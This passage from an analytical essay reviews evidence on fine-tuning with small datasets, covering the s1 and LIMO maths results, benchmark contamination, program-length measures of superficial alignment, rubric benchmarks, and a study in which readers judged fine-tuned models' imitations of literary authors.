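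Karouzos and colleagues also used GPT-5-nano to check some of their training data, which paired a larger model's answers with the forums' own replies. On the cooking questions, it rated the model's answer higher in 97.5 per cent of sampled pairs. The researchers take this as confirmation that the model's answers were better. That may be true, but no cook checked the answers, and GPT-5-nano may simply favour the style of model-written text.

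In an appendix, the researchers describe a model that learned only from engineers and treated cooking as a matter of managing heat and fat. The model judge rated its answers as helpful, along with those of a model that wrote like a cook. Karouzos and colleagues warn that such win rates may give too little weight to qualities "essential for true expert-level transfer". Chehbouni and colleagues advise anyone using a model judge to state what the criteria miss and describe the people involved. They cite research in which annotators familiar with gang activity disagreed strongly with annotators who weren't.

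### Costs and interests

Expert time is the main expense. ProfBench's annotators spent 10 to 20 hours on each task, so its 80 tasks took roughly 800 to 1,600 hours, not counting the reviewers' time. Once the rubrics exist, grading is cheap, at about 70 cents to run the chosen judge over the public half of the human-graded answers. Specialists' comparisons cover only the systems they compared, so each new release needs new votes. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of collecting them makes it hard to keep such a benchmark current. This is a strong practical argument for rubrics, even if a fresh comparison by specialists would be a better test of any single answer. However, published rubrics can leak into training data, so both PRBench and ProfBench keep some tasks private.

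The firms behind these benchmarks also have a commercial interest in the results. The PRBench paper was written entirely by Scale AI employees. Developers now use rubrics to train models as well as to grade them, so a seller of training data benefits if a benchmark shows that models lack professional judgment and that expert-written criteria can measure it. This is a reason to check the results rather than dismiss them, and PRBench's tasks and rubrics are public. Independent lawyers could write new rubrics for a sample of the tasks, without seeing the original ones, and check whether the models rank in the same order.

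## Small reasoning datasets tested on checkable answers

Competition maths problems have undisputed answers, unlike rubrics, which good lawyers can disagree about, so scores on them don't depend on anyone's preference. Two papers from early 2025 used such problems to test models tuned on small datasets. *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a 32-billion-parameter model from Alibaba, on 1,000 worked solutions, and *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned the same model on 817. Both greatly improved its scores.

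These experiments started from the "Instruct" version, which Alibaba had already trained as an assistant, so they show what a small dataset can add to a finished assistant. LIMA, by contrast, used its thousand examples to turn a base model into an assistant.

### Choosing the examples

Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions, mostly in maths but also in science, law and logic, and used Google's Gemini Flash Thinking to generate reasoning and an answer for each. They kept 384 examples they considered especially good. From the rest, they removed any question that Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct or the 7-billion-parameter version could solve. They then repeatedly picked a random subject and a question within it, favouring questions with long solutions, until they had 1,000 examples in total.

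The dataset's thousand examples contain 4.7 million tokens, about six times as many as LIMA's, though training on them took only 26 minutes on 16 chips. Almost half of the solutions are wrong (a model grader accepted only 53.6 per cent), but Muennighoff and colleagues kept them because they wanted to teach a way of reasoning, not a set of answers. If the model had improved mainly by absorbing facts from its training data, so many errors should have seriously hurt its performance.

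Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of maths problems. They removed those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts, then kept only problems that DeepSeek-R1 and other strong models often failed to solve. They gathered solutions from official answer sheets, people and several models, including DeepSeek-R1, and kept those that reached the right answer, explained the difficult steps and frequently checked intermediate results.

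### Scores before and after

AIME is an American exam for strong secondary-school students. Its answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, and each year's test set used here has 30 problems. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions written by experts. Muennighoff and colleagues used its Diamond subset, on which people with doctorates in the relevant field scored 69.7 per cent.

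| Test (% correct) | s1: before | s1: after | s1: after, with "Wait" | LIMO: before | LIMO: after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 26.7 | 50.0 | 56.7 | 16.5 | 57.1 |
| MATH-500 | 84.0 | 92.6 | 93.0 | 79.4 | 94.8 |
| GPQA | 49.0 | 56.6 | 59.6 | 48.0 | 66.7 |

The "Wait" column uses what Muennighoff and colleagues call budget forcing. When the model is about to stop reasoning, the program blocks the end-of-reasoning marker and adds "Wait", so the model continues. In one example, the model first counts two r's in "raspberry", then recounts after "Wait" and finds three. Budget forcing adds only two problems to the AIME score, and the column slightly overstates performance because no single number of "Wait"s in the published breakdown gives all three scores.

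Muennighoff and colleagues ran each AIME 2024 problem once and reported 26.7 per cent for the starting model, while Ye and colleagues averaged 16 attempts and reported 16.5 per cent for the same model. These scores differ by about three problems, so they are only approximate, but tuning added seven problems in the first study and about twelve in the second. LIMO's abstract makes the gain look larger by comparing the tuned model's 57.1 per cent with 6.5 per cent, which the same starting model scored after training on 100,000 examples from another dataset had made it worse.

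LIMO's GPQA result is probably the most impressive in the table, because all 817 training examples were maths problems. The s1 result is weaker. Without budget forcing, s1 answered 15 more of the 198 GPQA questions correctly, and chance could account for part of that gain. Its question pool also included 348 GPQA questions from outside the Diamond subset, and the selection procedure kept every one that Gemini had answered correctly, so the model had practised on questions of the same kind.

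LIMO also did much better on several exams in Chinese, although none of its training problems were in Chinese. Its score on a 2024 Chinese mathematics competition rose from 27.3 to 75.4 per cent. But it gained less than four points on Minerva, a set of undergraduate maths and science problems.

### Why style is a poor explanation

A program grades each answer by comparing a number with an answer key, so an authoritative tone can't raise the score, and a random guess on AIME has a one in a thousand chance of being right. The gains can't come mostly from learning to state answers in the expected form either, because the model already scored about 80 per cent on MATH-500 before the tuning.

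A longer solution gives a model more steps in which to work out the answer, but extra length alone was not enough to raise accuracy in an experiment by Muennighoff and colleagues. They cut the training examples off at 4,096 tokens, which removed the end of 74 per cent of them. The resulting model used an average of 20,721 reasoning tokens on each AIME problem and solved 30 per cent of the problems. A model trained on the complete examples used an average of 6,984 tokens and solved 50 per cent.

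They also gave the untuned model extra computation by having it solve each problem up to 64 times and taking its most common answer, but it still didn't match the tuned model. This controls for total computation but not for the length of a single solution, so longer reasoning may well account for part of the gain. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, found that across many models, longer answers were more often wrong. Hard problems probably produce both long answers and errors, but the finding still makes it difficult to argue that length alone raises scores.

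Unlike a greeting or a bulleted list, a model's habit of checking its work changes which answer it reaches. One could still call the habit a style, as defenders of the superficial alignment hypothesis might.

### What the starting model already knew

Ye and colleagues argue that a few examples suffice only when a model already knows the mathematics. To test this, they tuned Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an older model of the same size and architecture, on the same 817 solutions. It reached 10.0 per cent on AIME 2024 and 60.4 on MATH-500, compared with 57.1 and 94.8 for the newer Qwen2.5 model. The developers had greatly improved the maths and code in Qwen2.5's pretraining data, so the result fits the argument well. The control is imperfect because Ye and colleagues had used Qwen2.5 models to filter the problems and write some of the solutions.

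*Continually self-improving AI* (2026) goes further and says the s1 result reveals that reasoning ability is "latent in pretrained weights". The experiment can't establish that, because Alibaba had trained the starting model further after pretraining, and the model may have learned some of its reasoning then.

There is also a less flattering explanation for Qwen2.5's advantage, which is that it had seen the test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60 per cent of each problem and checked whether they could reproduce the rest word for word:

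| Test (% completed exactly) | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In one case, Qwen2.5-7B was given only the words "For how many positive integers n > 1 is". It correctly completed the question, which asks for how many n the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power, and gave the right answer, 7.

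Some completions are easy to guess, especially when only a few words are missing. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, 2026) therefore counts a problem as recalled only if a model can largely complete it and models from other families cannot. By this measure, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct recalled 11.4 per cent of MATH-500, while no model outside the Qwen2.5-Instruct family exceeded 1.6 per cent. Anand also found almost no recall in models fine-tuned from the heavily contaminated Qwen2.5-Math. Fine-tuning may hide contamination without removing its benefits, so low recall in s1 or LIMO would be weak evidence that contamination had not raised their scores.

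Contamination would have raised the scores before tuning too, so it explains the gains only if tuning made the memorised answers easier to retrieve, which can happen. Wu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning with random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, but on newly generated arithmetic problems only correct rewards brought steady improvement. However, *Seirênes* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved only 10.2 per cent of AIME 2024 before further training, so it is unlikely to have reliably memorised the full solutions.

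AIME 2025 is the best way to settle the matter, because it took place five months after Qwen2.5's release. Hochlehnert and colleagues tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after tuning on s1.1, a later version of the s1 data, and averaged ten runs. Its score rose from 7.3 to 21.0 per cent, or from about two problems to about six. On AIME 2024 it rose less, from 12.3 to 19.0. If memorised problems explained the improvement, we would expect the opposite. (Similar versions of several AIME 2025 problems were online before the contest, as Anand notes, so even this test may not be entirely clean.)

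### Who wrote the solutions, and how many are enough

Version s1.1 uses the same 1,000 questions as s1 but replaces Gemini's solutions with DeepSeek-R1's. Without budget forcing, this change raised the 32B model's score on AIME 2025 from 26.7 to 50.0 per cent. The score therefore depends heavily on which model writes the solutions, and DeepSeek-R1 had itself been trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. The 1,000 examples are only the last and least compute-intensive stage of a long training process.

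It is less clear that a thousand examples are as good as many more. When Muennighoff and colleagues trained on all 59,000 of their examples, the results were statistically indistinguishable from those with the 1,000 they had selected. But the confidence interval for the difference on AIME 2024 runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better with the full dataset, so the true difference could be large in either direction. Careful selection did help, since training on a random 1,000 from the same pool gave a score of 36.7 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 50.0 per cent for the selected 1,000.

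Ye and colleagues report that a model trained on 817 examples averaged 72.8 across ten tests, while one trained on 114,000 examples from the public dataset OpenThoughts averaged 58.3. But the model trained on the larger dataset scored lower on GPQA and elementary maths than it had before training. This is surprising because the larger dataset's solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, and something may have gone wrong in training or testing.

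The independent retest by Hochlehnert and colleagues favours larger datasets. The first three models below share a starting point, and both tuned ones learned from DeepSeek-R1's solutions. LIMR is a separate experiment with a different starting model:

| Model | AIME 2024 (%) | AIME 2025 (%) | MATH-500 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 12.3 | 7.3 | 77.1 |
| s1.1-7B (1,000 examples) | 19.0 | 21.0 | 80.8 |
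| OpenThinker-7B (a much larger set) | 30.5 | 26.0 | 88.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 20.7 | 8.7 | 64.3 |
| LIMR (1,389 examples) | 30.7 | 7.8 | 76.5 |

The 1,000 examples clearly helped, and the larger dataset helped more. A small model may need more demonstrations than a 32B one, which would explain why this result differs from s1's.

*LIMR* (2025) applied the "less is more" idea to reinforcement learning and found that 1,389 selected problems worked as well as 8,523. In the retest, its ten-point gain on AIME 2024 disappeared on AIME 2025. Hochlehnert and colleagues saw the same pattern in other models trained by reinforcement learning and attributed it to overfitting. Models tuned on worked solutions held up comparatively well. Small differences in score can also come from the evaluation program rather than the model. In the same study, s1.1 scored 22.2 per cent on AIME 2024 with one program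 and 17.7 per cent with another.

### Measuring superficiality by program length

These results reflect both a small dataset and extensive prior knowledge. In February 2026, Vergara-Browne and colleagues proposed a program-length measure that offers a way to compare the contributions of the two.

They start with a task, which consists of a range of questions, the probability of each, and a rule for scoring answers. In school arithmetic, a question might ask how many fruits three apples and two oranges make, and the rule gives "five" a score of 1. A program's score on the task is its expected score over all the questions. The complexity of task *T* at a target score δ is the length of the shortest program *P* that reaches the target:

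$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P) \ge \delta \,\}$$

This program has to contain everything it uses, including whatever it needs to understand English, so it would presumably be very long. Now let the program read the weights θ of a pretrained model without counting them towards its length:

$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\, \mathrm{len}(P) : \mathrm{score}_T(P_\theta) \ge \delta \,\}$$

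The difference between the two lengths is the information the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many useful tasks are very complex without a pretrained model but need only a short program with one.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues use the model itself to compress any training examples in the program. A token to which the model assigns probability *p* takes up about −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with an even chance takes up 1 bit and one with a chance of 1 in 1,024 takes up 10. Text close to what the model would generate itself therefore takes up little space. If the s1 dataset's 4.7 million tokens averaged one bit each, which is only a guess, they would take up about 590 kilobytes.

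In one of the paper's examples, the 32-billion-parameter Olmo3 solves 78.4 per cent of GSM8K's grade-school problems with a program of 151 kilobytes, the size of a single ImageNet photograph. At two bytes per weight, the model takes up about 64 gigabytes, some 400,000 times as much, so nearly all the information needed to reach that score was already in the model.

The 151 kilobytes exclude the standard software the program runs on and the work of finding the program. If a team searches tens of millions of problems for the best 817, only those 817 count toward the total. The figure is an upper bound, since a shorter program may exist.

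The definition is also consistent with the rising maths curves of Raghavendra and colleagues, since a higher target may need a longer program. Even the full GSM8K dataset in these experiments is only about 30 million bits, or less than 4 megabytes. A model that needs all of it still learns far less from it than it did in pretraining.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues deliberately don't say how short a program or how high a score the hypothesis requires. This makes it harder to refute, because no single curve can count decisively against it. They also had no good way to estimate a task's complexity without a pretrained model, so they could estimate only the program length with one.

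The scoring rule matters as much as the target, and the definition accepts any rule, including a crowd's votes. A short program might win the crowd's votes on legal questions, while satisfying lawyers might take a much longer one. LIMA's result would then be compatible with poor results with specialists, because the two would concern different tasks.

The same experiments suggest why s1 and LIMO needed so little data. The pretrained Olmo3-7B needed a program of about 5 million bits to reach its best GSM8K score. After its developers' full post-training, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits made hardly any difference to the score. Both reasoning teams started from a finished assistant, so much of the training they needed had probably already been done.

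### Changing only the final choice of words

Program length doesn't show what kind of change a model has undergone. Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, tried to separate changes in word choice from everything else. A language model's internal layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers, *h*. A final layer, *W*, converts these into a score for every possible next token. Chen and colleagues kept the base model LLaMA 2 fixed and trained only a correction to the last step:

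$$\text{scores} = (W + \Delta W)\,h$$

They adjusted ΔW to bring the next-token probabilities as close as possible to those of Meta's chat version of the same model. The corrected model processes a given text exactly as the base model does but may choose a different next token.

| LLaMA 2 version | Maths, 7B (%) | Maths, 13B (%) | TruthfulQA, 7B (%) | TruthfulQA, 13B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 3.7 | 6.6 | 34 | 23 |
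| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 5.8 | 11.4 | 42 | 51 |
| Base with corrected final layer | 14.0 | 22.6 | 66 | 55 |
| Chat | 23.0 | 32.4 | 68 | 71 |

On tests of harmful and toxic answers, the correction reproduced the chat version's entire improvement. On average, it reproduced 58 per cent of the gain in maths and 78 per cent of the gain on TruthfulQA. Much of alignment, though not all, therefore seems to lie in the choice of words. LIMA's examples, by contrast, produced less than a fifth of the chat version's gain in maths at either model size.

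One problem shows where the correction falls short. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model adds the three prices and answers $203. The corrected model opens with "To find the total cost", multiplies each price by the number of dozens, and correctly gets $204, $160 and $330, but then adds these to get $894. The chat version gives the right total, $694.

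The example also suggests that "superficial" isn't quite the right word, because a different opening led the model to work step by step, which corrected most of the calculation. Vergara-Browne and colleagues raise another objection to the method. Training only the final layer of Olmo3-7B gave them neither a short program nor a high score, and they see no reason to limit superficial changes to that layer. Both groups still agree that a fairly simple change can bring out much of what a base model knows. But Chen and colleagues studied ordinary chat models, so it is unclear how much of the s1 and LIMO gains a change to the final layer could reproduce.

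### Beyond the answer key

It is still unclear whether models that improve on checkable problems also improve at professional work. LIMO's gain on GPQA is a good reason for some optimism, since specialists wrote the questions and the model had trained only on maths. Careful, self-checking reasoning seems to help in other subjects too. But GPQA lists the possible answers, and professionals have to work those out themselves when they advise a client or treat a patient.

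Knowledge may also be harder to bring out than reasoning. With budget forcing, s1 beat OpenAI's o1-preview by 12 points on AIME 2024 but trailed it by almost 14 on GPQA. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) tested 14 reasoning models with varying amounts of reasoning, in some cases by adding "Wait" up to 12 times, and found that more reasoning was not yet effective for tasks that depend on knowledge. A model that lacks a fact is unlikely to find it by rechecking its reasoning.

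The method is also harder to apply outside maths. Both teams used reference answers to choose their training data, discarding problems that weaker models could already solve, and Ye and colleagues kept only solutions that reached the right result. Contracts and treatment plans have no such answer key, so someone qualified would have to judge the thousand examples before training, as well as the model's answers afterwards.

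## Fiction written by fine-tuned models: trained writers and lay readers

Fiction has no answer key either, and readers judge style as part of the skill. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author's voice, even experts prefer it* (January 2026), Paramveer Dhillon describes an experiment in which language models and trained writers imitated well-known authors. Expert readers mostly preferred the human imitations when the models were only prompted, but they preferred a model's imitations after researchers fine-tuned it on an author's books.

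Earlier studies had suggested a simpler pattern. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) lists two in which ordinary readers favoured AI texts over human ones and two in which literary experts favoured the human ones. On their own, those studies might suggest that expert grading reliably finds a model's faults.

### The contest

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) reports the full experiment. Doctoral students in English literature chose 50 authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie, Margaret Atwood and Virginia Woolf. The models competed against 28 writers from leading American MFA programmes, not against the 50 authors themselves (the Master of Fine Arts is the highest US degree in creative writing). The 28 writers earned $75 for each excerpt and had no time limit.

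Each writer received 20 passages by the author being imitated, a description of the author's style and a detailed summary of another passage, then wrote up to 450 words about the events in that summary. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro were given the same prompt. For 30 living authors, the researchers also fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's books, leaving out the passage it would have to imitate.

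Readers saw one human and one AI excerpt in random order, without knowing who or what had written them. To judge quality, they had to choose the better-written excerpt. To judge voice, they also saw the author's original passage and had to choose the excerpt closer to it. The trained readers were the same 28 writers, who never judged their own work. The lay readers were 516 college-educated people recruited online. Three trained readers and about 20 lay readers judged each pair.

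The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt, so 50 per cent would be a draw:

| Question | Readers | Prompted models (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closer to the author's voice | Trained | 29 | 74 |
| Closer to the author's voice | Lay | 51 | 80 |
| Better written | Trained | 27 | 58 |
| Better written | Lay | 57 | 70 |

On voice, trained readers chose the fine-tuned model's excerpts 74 per cent of the time, nearly three times as often as the human ones. Chakrabarty and colleagues report this as an odds ratio of 8.16, which looks more dramatic because their analysis counts every comparison twice, once for each excerpt, and this in effect squares the odds.

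Fine-tuning raised the AI's share of quality votes by 31 points among trained readers but by only 13 among lay readers. A leaderboard based on the lay votes would have ranked the prompted models above the trained writers. It would have hidden the weakness that the trained readers saw and much of the improvement from fine-tuning.

The two columns aren't quite comparable, because only 30 of the 50 authors had a fine-tuned model and the prompted results average three models. But the improvement remains when the same authors are compared. With both groups of readers combined, the median author's AI share rose by 34 points on voice and 13 on quality.

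The trained readers' 58 per cent on quality is a fairly narrow win, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 52 to 64. But they mostly agreed on which excerpt in each pair was better, so the narrow margin doesn't mean that they found the excerpts hard to tell apart. Their agreement (kappa = 0.67) implies that two trained readers chose the same excerpt about 84 per cent of the time, compared with only about 63 per cent for two lay readers.

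The interval is probably too narrow, however, because it accounts for each reader voting many times but not for the small number of AI excerpts. Each fine-tuned model wrote only one, so the whole right-hand column depends on 30 excerpts.

### How light the tuning was

The training sets ranged from 0.89 million tokens for Tony Tulathimutte, who had published two books, to 10.9 million for Orhan Pamuk. These figures match what OpenAI would have billed at $25 per million tokens, so they may count the text once for every training pass, of which there were three for most authors. If so, Tulathimutte's set contained about 300,000 tokens of distinct text, less than half as much as LIMA's.

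The researchers cut the books into excerpts of 250 to 650 words, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained the model to write the excerpt from the description. A novel of 65,000 words would provide roughly 145 examples. That is light tuning by the standards of this field, but GPT-4o had already been trained as an assistant, as had the starting model for s1 and LIMO.

The fine-tuned models still received far more text than the human writers. According to a companion paper, *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), fine-tuning used an average of 583 times as many tokens as prompting. The writers were given only 20 passages, though they could have read more of an author's work on their own. The contest is therefore a better test of what fine-tuning can achieve than of whether models have more literary talent than people.

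The researchers also had GPT-4o fix errors, awkward constructions and inconsistencies in the fine-tuned model's excerpts, and they generated a new excerpt if the first left out part of the required content. By contrast, one of the printed human excerpts still contains the misspelling "fanatasizing". These steps could have affected the trained readers' verdict on quality, where the margin was only 58 to 42, but they are unlikely to explain the much larger gain on voice.

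### Why the trained readers changed sides

Readers had to explain each choice, and the paper prints some of their reasons. In one passage imitating Tulathimutte, a man called Kant comes out to everyone he knows by email and is disappointed when they take it well. The version by prompted GPT-4o compared the following weeks to "an overcooked spaghetti noodle" and Kant's subject lines to tarot cards. All three trained readers preferred the human version. Two objected to the noodle simile, two objected to the tarot comparison, and one praised the human writer's restraint.

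The same human excerpt then lost to the fine-tuned model's version, again by three votes to none. Readers praised the model's idiosyncratic voice, humour and internet slang, and one called the human version "very distant and expository".

Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the reversal to fine-tuning removing the habits that make AI writing recognisable. Pangram, a commercial detector, identified 97 per cent of the prompted excerpts as AI-written but only 3 per cent of the fine-tuned ones. Trained readers were much less likely to choose prompted excerpts with high detection scores, while lay readers hardly avoided them.

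This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The density of clichés accounted for only 16 per cent of the link between detection scores and trained readers' choices. All three measured features of style together accounted for about 25 per cent. The researchers also report that detectability mattered less after fine-tuning, but only one of the 30 excerpts (3 per cent) was still detectable, so they had little data to test this.

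Light tuning gave LIMA's base model the manner of an assistant, whereas here it seems to have replaced that manner with a novelist's. A change of style can be a real gain in competence, because word choice is a large part of a novelist's work, though one could call both changes superficial and GPT-4o may well have been pretrained on many of these novels. Trained readers were wrong to be impressed only if the style concealed some other fault, such as a weak plot, which 450 words would rarely reveal. Dhillon told the University of Michigan that he expects models to imitate a voice in longer works before they can write a strong novel without guidance.

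### The voice the model missed

The median fine-tuned model won 83 per cent of its comparisons on voice. The model trained on Tulathimutte won 13 of 72, or 18 per cent, and was the only one of the 30 to win less than half. But it won 40 of 72 on quality, or 56 per cent.

Lay readers cast 63 of the 72 votes on each question, so the failure on voice mostly reflects their judgment. On voice, they chose the model's excerpt at most 21 per cent of the time, even if all nine trained votes went against it. On quality, the three printed votes from trained readers went to the model, so its share of the lay vote was between 49 and 59 per cent. Many lay readers therefore thought the excerpt was well written but didn't sound like Tulathimutte.

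Dhillon offers two explanations. Tulathimutte has written fewer books, so the model had less to learn from. His style also combines transgressive humour, internet slang and sudden changes of tone, which are hard to reproduce without making them generic or tame.

The first explanation fits poorly with the paper's finding that the amount of training text had no detectable relationship with success. It's still possible, because Tulathimutte's training set was the smallest and imitation may fail below some minimum. The second seems right for his work, but the printed excerpt is neither generic nor tame, and trained readers praised its humour and slang. The model may also have produced an unlucky sample. The study had only one excerpt per author, so there is no way to tell whether his voice is hard to imitate or this attempt was just poor.

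### How far experts differ

The trained readers agreed with each other unusually well for a subjective task. For comparison, *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) lists a kappa of 0.27 for experts applying tests of story craft to 48 stories and an average of 0.17 across 48 studies of manuscript reviewing. Lawyers and finance professionals reached 0.59 on PRBench, but they were checking written criteria.

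*Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B could predict individual experts' exact scores. Nine experts, three in language-processing research and six in the IT industry, had scored a total of 438 business proposals on six qualities, such as technical validity and innovativeness. Without examples, the model matched one expert's scores 34 per cent of the time and another's only 2 per cent. After LoRA fine-tuning on a small number of each expert's own scores, its match rate ranged from 22 to 46 per cent.

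This is indirect evidence that the experts disagree, since it measures how far each expert is from a model, not from the other experts. But if the experts scored similar proposals by similar standards, we would expect a model with no information about the individual expert to match them all about equally well.

Some of the difficulty comes from the model. On average, its scores matched the experts' 36 per cent of the time on technical validity, but only 4 per cent on innovativeness, 6 per cent on whether the product meets a need, and 10 per cent on competitive advantage. Lin, Hirota and colleagues suggest that experts judge these last three qualities by outside knowledge and personal values, which the model can't find in the proposal. That would explain poor predictions, but not predictions worse than random guessing, which would match 10 per cent of the time on a ten-point scale. To match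 only 4 per cent of the time, the model must be consistently giving scores that the experts rarely give. Market size surely requires outside knowledge too, yet it was among the easier qualities to predict.

The experts also filled in a questionnaire, after scoring, about how they decide on scores. When the researchers added these answers to the information used to edit the model, its predictions got worse for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on judgments they can't put into words, or may have described their standards inaccurately because they did so after scoring. The editing method may also be to blame, because it was designed to change facts, not tastes. The result suggests that asking experts for their general standards is a poor substitute for having them write criteria for each task, but it doesn't show that written criteria are useless.

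Experts don't always agree with their own earlier scores, either. When they rescored some proposals about three months later, only 37.5 per cent of the scores were the same, and the rest had moved by one point. The paper doesn't report the number of scores, which could be as few as eight given the published percentages, so this is very weak evidence.

### What an expert's verdict means here

Lay readers who enjoyed the prompted models' prose wanted something different from a piece of writing than trained readers did. Their preference was not a mistake, unlike the crowd workers' failure to notice errors in assertive answers. A trained reader's dislike of a simile is not a factual judgment like a physician's finding that a dose is wrong, which holds however many lay readers vote for the answer. Dhillon says the lay readers gave more weight to clarity and flow, while the trained readers were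 more sensitive to stock metaphors and over-explained emotions.

One response is to define quality by expert agreement. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) quotes a definition from psychology under which a product is creative to the extent that expert raters independently agree that it is. By this definition, anyone who accepts the trained readers' verdict against the prompted models must also accept their verdict for the fine-tuned model, even though it favors a machine.

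But the definition depends heavily on who counts as an expert. These 28 readers came from similar American programmes, which may have taught them to dislike the same things. Editors, critics or novelists trained elsewhere might have agreed with each other just as much but preferred different excerpts. The question the experts are asked also matters, because readers can admire a book's prose and still decide against publishing it. In a 1975 experiment, the publisher Houghton Mifflin rejected a retyped copy of Jerzy Kosinski's prize-winning novel *Steps*, submitted under a pseudonym, while praising its writing and style.

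*Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation* (2026) treats this kind of disagreement as a structural feature of creative evaluation rather than noise to average away. Lin, Hirota and colleagues likewise recommend representing the range of expert views instead of a single score. For fiction, that means at least reporting trained and lay readers' judgments separately, since an average of the 27 and 57 per cent for the prompted models' writing would describe neither group.

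Voice can be judged more objectively than quality, because an imitation can be compared with the author's books. The best judges of voice might be people who have read most of an author's work, rather than MFA graduates or the general public. The researchers didn't select readers on that basis, and someone who had never read Tulathimutte had only a single passage to judge from.
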